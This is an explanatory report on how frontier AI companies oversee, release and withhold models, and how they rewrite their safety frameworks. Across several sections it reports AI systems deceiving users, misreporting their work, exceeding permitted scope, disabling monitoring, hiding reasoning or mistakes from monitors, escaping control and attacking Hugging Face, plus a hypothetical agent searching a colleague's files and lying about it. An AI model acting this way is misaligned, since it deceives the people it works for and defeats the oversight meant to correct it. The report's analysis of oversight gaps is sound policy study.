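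The arithmetic does not show how much bad behaviour Anthropic misses, because the 50 transcripts are not a random sample. The filters are supposed to pick out the worst. Suppose ten transcripts in a given week contain serious sabotage. If the monitors flag nine of them and the filters pass eight to the reviewers, people could catch eight of the ten by reading only 50 transcripts. But if the monitors have the same blind spots as the agents and flag only two, people will miss at least eight. Reading 5,000 flagged transcripts instead of 50 would not uncover the eight that the monitors never flagged.

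The count also leaves out the engineers who gave the agents their tasks and look at the results. These engineers do supervise the agents, though often in a hurry. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company admitting that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

The important missing number is the share of serious problems that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. A company could estimate it by planting faults in agents' work and counting how many its staff find. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI listed standards for its reviewers as future work.

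The monitors also have known gaps. OpenAI's agents have started other agents with monitoring turned off, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". In its December account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI accepted that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

Transcript review is also far too slow to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That is fast enough to discover and correct a bad habit, but only the monitors that block actions, or an alert to someone who can stop the agents, could interrupt an attack in time.

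In a serious incident, filters built for ordinary weeks could select the wrong 50 transcripts for staff to read. This danger is more realistic than the one Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which an incident produces 5,000 flags at once and clearing them at 50 a week takes about two years. Their example is not very convincing because Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags every week, and its staff do not try to read them all. The company would also move more people onto the job in an emergency.

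### Who still makes the decisions

People still decide whether to start a large training run, deploy a model or release it. Pistillo and colleagues say so in the body of their report, naming chief executives, chief scientists, RSOs and safety committees as the decision-makers. In their summary, they make the more alarming claim that the rise to 26% means safety assessments and deployment decisions are "increasingly handed off to AI agents". The figure does not support that. An agent that leads a task makes many small choices, but a person still approves the result, and none of this is evidence of an agent approving a model.

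In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left to people was setting the overall direction. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect agents to become able, between 2027 and 2028, to develop their own successors without human involvement. If that happens, a company that has not already chosen which decisions to reserve for people would have to choose under much greater commercial pressure.

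A person can also approve a decision without really making it. In one trial, AI agents were secretly told to favour a particular option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. Executives deciding whether to release a dangerous model would presumably be more careful than these participants, but they depend on summaries, and AI agents now help to write the tests, run them and analyse the findings. An earlier version of Heron may have prepared much of the evidence that the company's chief executive sees for Heron's safety.

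### What "deploy" means in law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the clearest official example of equating deployment with release. Section 3(8) defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and Section 4(b) prohibits a developer from deploying a system without complying with the bill. The prohibition would therefore never apply to a company's strongest model if the company kept it in-house permanently.

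The senators did consider the danger inside companies. Their bill tells the government to evaluate whether AI systems could scheme against people or escape human control, and Section 4(a) requires developers to take part whether or not they deploy anything. But the bill mistakenly begins enforcement only when a system is released outside the company.

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but both add separate duties for internal use. A large developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers. It must also review its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

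Neither law defines "extensively". A model running as thousands of agents across a company surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the word covers a research model tested for a few weeks, as one was at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

Kwon and Casper examined these three texts and the European Union's rules as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps: unclear scope, checks at fixed moments on systems that keep changing, and too little information for regulators.

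| Rules | Coverage of internal use | What leads to a new check | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Extensive" use, with no definition | Quarterly summaries and the company's own test of a substantial change | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with a link to New York | The same | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
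| Federal bill | A duty to take part, but a prohibition only on outside access | Annual updates to Congress | Code, training data and parameters, if they ask |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covered as "own use" | A change that the company considers material | A general framework; detailed reports once a model is on the market |

The European rules probably reach further than the American ones. Article 3(11) of the AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its "own use". Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that a company should not be able to use this exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial work. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model with access to Slack and the company's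 code seems to fit this description, but regulators have not tested this reading.

### Checks on a model that keeps changing

Public models have version numbers, and customers complain if the models change without warning. Internal models lack both of these checks. Engineers might assess one in January, train it on the company's own code in February, and then connect it to other agents. By March it might be able to do things that nobody had tested for, even though each change looked small.

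SB 53 lets a large developer decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, but section 22757.12(a)(6) requires it to explain how it decides. New York's law has the same provision. A developer could sincerely judge each of Heron's changes to be minor and report nothing until the next quarterly summary. That summary limits the delay to three months, but a company can go from one generation of models to the next in less time.

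The European Code of Practice is more specific. Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to more tools. OpenAI's move from research to internal deployment, which adds several powerful tools at once, looks like that sort of change. But the company still judges whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds.

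Companies' own documents are not much firmer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. This wording permits continuous assessment but does not commit OpenAI to it. OpenAI's reviews between stages are an improvement because they add a check when access expands. But they do not settle what happens to a model that stays at the internal stage for six months while engineers keep improving it.

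### What regulators cannot see

When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and competitors look for faults. A model used only inside the company gets no comparable scrutiny. According to NDTV, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged in a written response to METR's findings in November that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast AI is advancing because most research happens inside the laboratories.

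California and New York require quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, but Section 22757.12(d) of California's law requires only summaries. Companies do not have to send the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to check whether a summary is accurate. A company could truthfully report that it monitors all its agents without mentioning that people read only 50 transcripts a week.

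The federal bill would let officials demand far more, including a model's parameters, but they would have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which officials need information about an internal system to establish that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until they have done so. New York's register of developers solves part of this problem by identifying which companies to watch, though not which models those companies are using.

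Kwon and Casper say European regulators would mainly see a company's general framework for an internal model, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. But on their reading of Recital 97, building a model into an internal system puts it on the market, so the company should have to submit the detailed report too. If regulators adopt this broader reading, they may see more than Kwon and Casper suggest.

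All four sets of rules rely partly on learning about problems after they happen. Incident reports are useful, but they cover only what the company has noticed. California also protects staff who report serious risks if their work involves assessing or managing those risks, and these staff may know things that aren't in any summary.

### The case against delaying release

Most proposals for safer AI ask companies to wait before they release a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that waiting can make things worse if the company keeps using the model in the meantime.

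The argument concerns an internal model that helps build its successor. If the internal model has harmful aims, it may pass them on, and a test just before the successor's release comes too late to prevent that. A very capable successor might hide its aims during the test, or people might release it anyway because it was so useful. According to the essay, the earlier internal use is therefore the better point to intervene.

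Delaying release also has drawbacks. While a company holds back its best model, a few executives and perhaps some officials have abilities that nobody else can use. The public does not know how far AI has advanced, independent researchers cannot examine the model, and defenders cannot use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Giving access to selected partners helps with some of this but, according to the essay, loses most of the benefit.

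The essay tentatively advises companies to delay a model's release only if they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it recommends release before the company uses them for that research. Few companies would want to do this, because it would give competitors the advantage that made the model valuable.

The essay accepts several objections to its argument. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, particularly with biological weapons, where attackers may have a bigger advantage over defenders than in hacking. A public model also helps rival companies do research faster or train their own models on its answers, and the essay says this acceleration may be the largest drawback of release. Delaying release first might also build support for slowing internal use later.

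The essay said in June that models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe, but that may not be true of later models. By September OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability Critical. Releasing Astra early, without its safeguards, would have helped defenders, but it would also have given the same ability to anyone with an account.

The argument is strongest against a rule that only stops release. Part of it holds even if one doubts that an AI could ever take over the world. OpenAI never intended to release the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so delaying a launch could not have prevented the attack.

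Government action has not always separated public release from internal use. According to the essay, US officials used export controls to delay Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. The controls may also have delayed Fable's internal use, but they did not delay its development. In August, OpenAI came closer to what the essay recommends by restricting internal work on Astra as well as slowing its release. Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos while the public waited for access.

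## Deciding whether and how to release a model

Staff at a frontier developer may know a model well by the time executives consider launching it. OpenAI gave its employees GPT-6 Astra weeks before customers could buy it. Executives weigh what staff have found alongside trials with users, the supply of chips, competitors' plans and the date of the next big event.

### What the executives weigh

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that staff made on a ChatGPT model before launch:

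- *Offline evaluations.* Staff ran the model on sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation to estimate how useful it would be.
- *Spot checks.* Experienced employees talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as it should. They called these "vibe checks".
- *Safety evaluations.* Staff tested whether malicious users could get harmful help, and how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, they also tested for severe risks.
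- *A/B tests.* A small number of users got the new model, and staff looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

In early 2025, a bad result on some safety evaluations could block a launch. Staff also tested for deception and for hallucination, where a model makes things up, but used those results mainly to track progress.

A company also needs enough chips to serve the customers it expects. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began with a limited number of organisations and said it had to add computing capacity before opening access more widely, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI also kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The first restriction was due to computing capacity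 and the second to safety, so someone who read only that the release was "limited" could easily have mistaken one reason for the other.

Customers make plans around a launch date. Cognition, for example, added Astra to its coding agent, Devin, on launch day. According to the newsletter ZURB, many paying ChatGPT users could not use Astra at first, and Sam Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout". Executives hear such complaints immediately, but they may never hear from the people a longer delay would have protected.

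Competitors affect how a company presents and prices a new model, and can change how much risk it will accept in releasing one. The Financial Times saw Astra's launch as OpenAI's way of showing that it had retaken the lead from Anthropic. OpenAI charged the same for Astra as Anthropic did for its best model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

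Some release dates are set outside the safety process. OpenAI usually shows new products at its annual developer conference, and it sets the conference date long before anyone knows the test results. Governments can also delay releases. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after US officials raised concerns about hacking (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

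### Options between yes and no

Executives rarely have to choose between releasing everything to everyone and releasing nothing.

| Option | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Defenders get a head start | The company picks the defenders |
| A more restricted version | Claude Fable 5 | Most customers get most of the ability | The safeguards may fail |
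| Sending risky requests to another model | Claude Fable 5.1 | Customers still get an answer | A filter has to recognise the risk |
| Delay | GPT-6 Astra in August | More time for tests and security | Staff may keep using the model |
| More training | GPT-6.1 Astra | Training may remove the fault | The new version needs new tests |
| Sharing only the results | Mathematical proofs from unreleased models | The public benefits without having access | Outsiders cannot examine the model |

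Anthropic combined several of these in September 2026, when it sold one model under two names. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone but refused high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or handed them to Claude Opus models. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was available only to organisations Anthropic had vetted.

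Deciding which requests to hand over to a weaker model involves a commercial choice. Suppose Heron receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Heron would still answer 50 dangerous requests, while about 100,000 harmless ones would go to the weaker model. The company could make the filter stricter to catch some of the 50, but then more paying customers would get worse answers. Product and safety staff could argue about how strict the filter should be for months after the launch.

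### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from several changes that had each looked good alone. One rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, and penalised it for answers like those marked with a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

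Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the danger for some time. The company released the new version on the basis of the evaluations and A/B test, despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

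Those numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it, so a model that had learned to flatter users would score well because it flattered them. The testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI said it should, so their unease deserved more weight, even though they couldn't quantify it.

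OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. Staff monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday saw that it was not working as intended. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised that deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release, and explain the known limitations of small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

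The company wrote this account itself, using "we" throughout, and does not say who made the decision or whether anyone argued hard against it. But its admission that it launched the product despite its own testers' doubts is credible, because a company has little reason to make that up.

### Mythos Preview and the public version

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. The company could not easily remove this ability before selling the model, because its hacking skill came from its general skill at understanding and changing software.

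Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling generally.

The company publicly defended the restriction. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to release models of the same class, after first trying out new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the selected partners, accepted the argument in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, calling the dangers credible and the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

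On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic's position had changed. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

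Anthropic said in April that it meant to develop safeguards and release such models later. By June it had done roughly that, though faster than many people expected. The dates alone don't support the conclusion that its caution in April was insincere or that it later yielded to commercial pressure.

Whether June was too early depends on how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic followed its plan, but the safeguards could still have worked poorly. Filters can fail for a long time without anyone noticing, as in Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap.

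The restricted release could still bring in revenue. Anthropic set prices for Glasswing participants of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and later charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The limited release also brought the company a lot of attention and put its best model in front of large potential customers. Even if Anthropic's reasons for holding Mythos Preview back were entirely about safety, it would still have had a business reason to prefer the partial release.

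### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company intended the model to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex.

The new model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But tests showed it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*, or keeping to the actions the user has permitted. It would continue without asking and sometimes use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

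Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on reporting its work, and described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle.

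Suppose an engineer asks Heron to fix a payroll program, and Heron finds that it needs a password. A lazy model gives up immediately. A good one tries everything it is allowed to do, then asks for the password. An overstepping model searches a colleague's files until it finds one. A deceptive model does the same, then tells the engineer it never needed a password. Customers pay for persistence, but training that rewards finishing the job can easily reward searching the files too.

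OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode that behaviour such as deception could stop a launch. Seventeen months later, it acted on that promise by withholding the successor to GPT-6 Astra because of how the successor behaved. It had released Astra despite a Critical rating for hacking because it judged the safeguards sufficient, so a model's abilities alone did not determine either decision.

Jain's statement gave no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, an Israel National News article quoting CNBC, reports that Jain also said OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" when shipping to users. Jain wanted internal development to be safe too, but did not say the same standard applied.

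The decision probably did OpenAI less commercial harm than its timing suggested. OpenAI's developer conference began the next day, and the company competes with Anthropic for the developers who attend. But GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the range the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. OpenAI could also show developers "dots", the agents it had built on GPT-6 Astra, without contradicting its decision.

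There were other reasons to be careful that week. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after the September escape, and Altman had just joined calls for a slower pace of development. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been embarrassing at best. Business customers also would not want an agent that lies about its work, so safety and commercial interests partly coincided.

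Most news reports said that OpenAI had scrapped the model's launch, but the Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* called it a delay. Both were partly right. OpenAI dropped one finished version but planned to keep refining the underlying model while it investigated what had gone wrong, according to Digital Trends. That work could shape later GPT-6 models. Further training may remove the fault if staff find its cause, but if they only train the model until it passes the tests it failed, they may teach it to hide the behaviour.

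### Staff who doubt that release can be safe

In November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies' next models might never be fit for release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough. Some people in these debates wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

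The sources described models that hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

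Other evidence supports some of what the sources said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so the company has a stronger model than the ones in its products. An unreleased OpenAI model led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also published evidence that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate mistakes from a monitor that read its reasoning.

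The claim that "many employees" share these doubts is harder to assess. Two dozen sources can show that the argument exists at both companies, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Mills did not say how many of the sources worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Even among these sources, some thought researchers could solve the control problem.

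The fear about profits is a prediction about what executives will do, and it is reasonable at OpenAI, given how executives answered the two employees who warned them about monitoring. But Mills gave no example of a chief executive releasing a model after staff formally advised against it. Such a case would be the most direct evidence, though the companies' published accounts might not reveal it.

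Politicians reacted at once. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that companies should not release technology they cannot control. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which is the main objection to relying only on withholding release.

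### Does money always win?

Commercial interest doesn't decide every launch, at least not in a simple way. The employees' fear, taken to its extreme, implies that it does, though none of these politicians went that far. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in September, and in August it had slowed Astra while its main competitor kept going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time.

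A more careful version of the belief is consistent with these examples. Commercial interest can influence what a company measures long before anyone discusses a launch. In the GPT-4o case, staff gave the most weight to whether users liked the product, which a consumer business would naturally measure, and no executive had to overrule a safety team to protect sales. Commercial interest can also affect how long a restriction lasts and how strict a filter is. None of the three cases shows what a company would do if its one valuable model posed a risk that customers would never notice and it had no substitute to sell.

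The opposite mistake is to treat a withheld model as proof that the company's process works, since one success doesn't show what failures got through. That conclusion would help anyone who wants to leave safety to the developers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, holds that the companies should manage the risks themselves, according to CBS News. It did not report that he used GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence, which would be weak support for his view.

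If two companies each prepare 20 models and updates for release in a year, and five at each company have a serious fault, the company with better reviewers may look worse. When reviewers at one company catch only one fault before launch, the public hears about one responsible decision and may not learn of the other four faults for months, while a company that catches all five is known for five failed models. To tell which company reviews its models better, outsiders would need to know how many faults turned up after launch.

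The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's tests can detect some kinds of deception and that its leaders will sometimes act on the result. But the company had trained the model almost to the point of launch before deciding that its behaviour was unacceptable. A process that worked well at every stage would have caught the problem while researchers were still choosing what to reward.

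## How companies rewrite their own safety rules

The executives bound by a safety framework can usually change it. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework once and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again.

### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model can go ahead, and they also propose changes to the company's safety policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees cannot block a change themselves, but they elect most of the board.

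Outsiders get very little notice of rule changes. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. Since February 2026, it has promised only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can first learn of a change on the day it applies. Anthropic does keep a public log of changes and copies of old versions, so anyone can compare them.

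Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend changes to the framework itself. OpenAI's leadership presumably decides whether to adopt them, as it does with SAG's other recommendations. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and has a separate process for approving updates.

Anthropic has twice relaxed a rule around the time the rule began to matter. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months in the next version of its policy, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of a model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that process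 a model's parameters. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also had a reason for the second change. The standard was meant to stop large numbers of amateurs from getting help with weapons, and amateurs were more likely to get that help by tricking a public model than from an employee who had stolen one. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider who reads only the policy cannot tell whether staff would have proposed either change if the old rule had not been about to cause trouble.

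### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model reached a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company had to go through several steps:

1. It could use a quicker substitute that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking certain answers.
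2. If no substitute was good enough, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it had to delete the model's parameters.
3. It had to monitor any new model during pre-training, and pause if that model became as capable as the one it could not yet protect.

Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely, but it promised to warn people inside the company that pauses could happen.

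Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides the old commitments into two groups. One column of a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The next lists its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

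The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that dramatically speeds up research. It recommends that any developer with such a model show that even a hostile government could not steal it, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and published reports on the results. It could keep all of these substantial promises and still not meet the standard it recommends.

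| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Substitute, withdraw or pause | Duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security for AI that dramatically speeds up research | Protection against theft by governments, as a requirement | The same protection, as a recommendation to the industry |
| A competitor with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the danger and lobbies for rules | Anthropic may cite the competitor, with approval from the board and the LTBT if this plays a major role |
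| Telling the board and the LTBT | Before going ahead with a release | Promptly after approving a Risk Report |
| Telling the US government | When a model needs more than basic safeguards | No equivalent promise |
| Public information | Summaries of reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |
| Outside review | Expert advice and a yearly check on procedure | The yearly check, plus a published review of some Risk Reports |

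The new version therefore has weaker rules on stopping but stronger rules on disclosure. It also requires the company to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 covers three situations involving competitors:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it loses its lead.
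- *Every competitor is careful.* Anthropic has strong evidence that all the others with such models can make that argument. It will match their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

A single careless competitor with a similar model would cancel both duties to delay, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. This is also when people worry most about a race, so the appendix offers the least protection in the situation where it would be most useful.

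Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made it explicit that the company could choose to pause in other situations. Version 3.2 gave the trust its role in outside reviews. Version 3.3 broadened the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in one way and narrowed it in another. The threshold now covers weapons about as bad as past catastrophes such as COVID-19, rather than only far worse ones. But a model now has to replace a rare expert to meet it, where before it only had to help a weapons team significantly.

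Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold for faster research so that it counts only an acceleration in AI progress as a whole. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its old pace, that would not count, even though the tools had doubled the speed of research compared with what it would have been. The same version required Anthropic to give a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

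Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, four months after making it harder to meet. That doesn't fit the cynical view that companies narrow thresholds to avoid crossing them.

Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding could have triggered much stricter requirements. Once AI caused "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic would have had to secure the model against theft by governments and restrict it until that security was in place. But the old policy defined the threshold differently. Anthropic estimated that models had been improving as if their training compute grew about 35-fold a year, and it set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The evidence from November 2026 might not have met that threshold, so it isn't certain that the old policy would have forced a pause.

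### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may end up leading AI development. Staff who worked on the rewrite also gave practical reasons. They thought the company might reach the highest thresholds within about two years, and they saw no way to secure a model against the best-funded governments by then without a long pause, perhaps of years. They also thought the old rules pressured staff to conclude that a model was below a threshold, because the consequences of finding it above one were so severe.

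They thought the old policy had helped. It got many departments to work together on filters against weapons requests, which might otherwise have been nobody's priority. From this they concluded that a difficult but achievable goal improves safety more than an impossible one.

Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that some people had relied on it when deciding where to work. They argued that a policy isn't a real commitment if the company can drop it when it becomes hard to keep. They also rejected the idea that this was an ordinary update, because they had expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the duty to stop.

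Defenders pointed out that when METR proposed such policies in 2023, it suggested an exception for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic's footnote was an exception of that kind. This answers the charge that the company had promised to stop whatever happened, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because Anthropic did not use the exception. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen, but it removed the general duty to pause anyway.

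Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it did not violate it. But it had told the public that it was making a commitment, and it was reasonable for people to believe that. Even if the company is right that the new rules are better, it withdrew a promise when it adopted them.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a high-risk model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the update set stronger requirements for reducing risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models misbehaving inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of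 a commitment".

The 2025 version also added a clause about competitors. If another developer produces a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must meet five conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
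- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

Under these conditions, OpenAI cannot use the clause simply because a competitor has released a similar model. When it released Astra, its first Critical model, OpenAI argued that its own safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on the clause.

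On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

Meanwhile OpenAI's practice changed faster than its written framework. In August the company halted only part of the work on Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This did not necessarily break the framework's rule about halting development, because OpenAI had not yet finally decided that Astra was Critical. But outsiders had to judge the company's most dangerous release so far against a document OpenAI had already called out of date.

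### How two companies can lower their safeguards together

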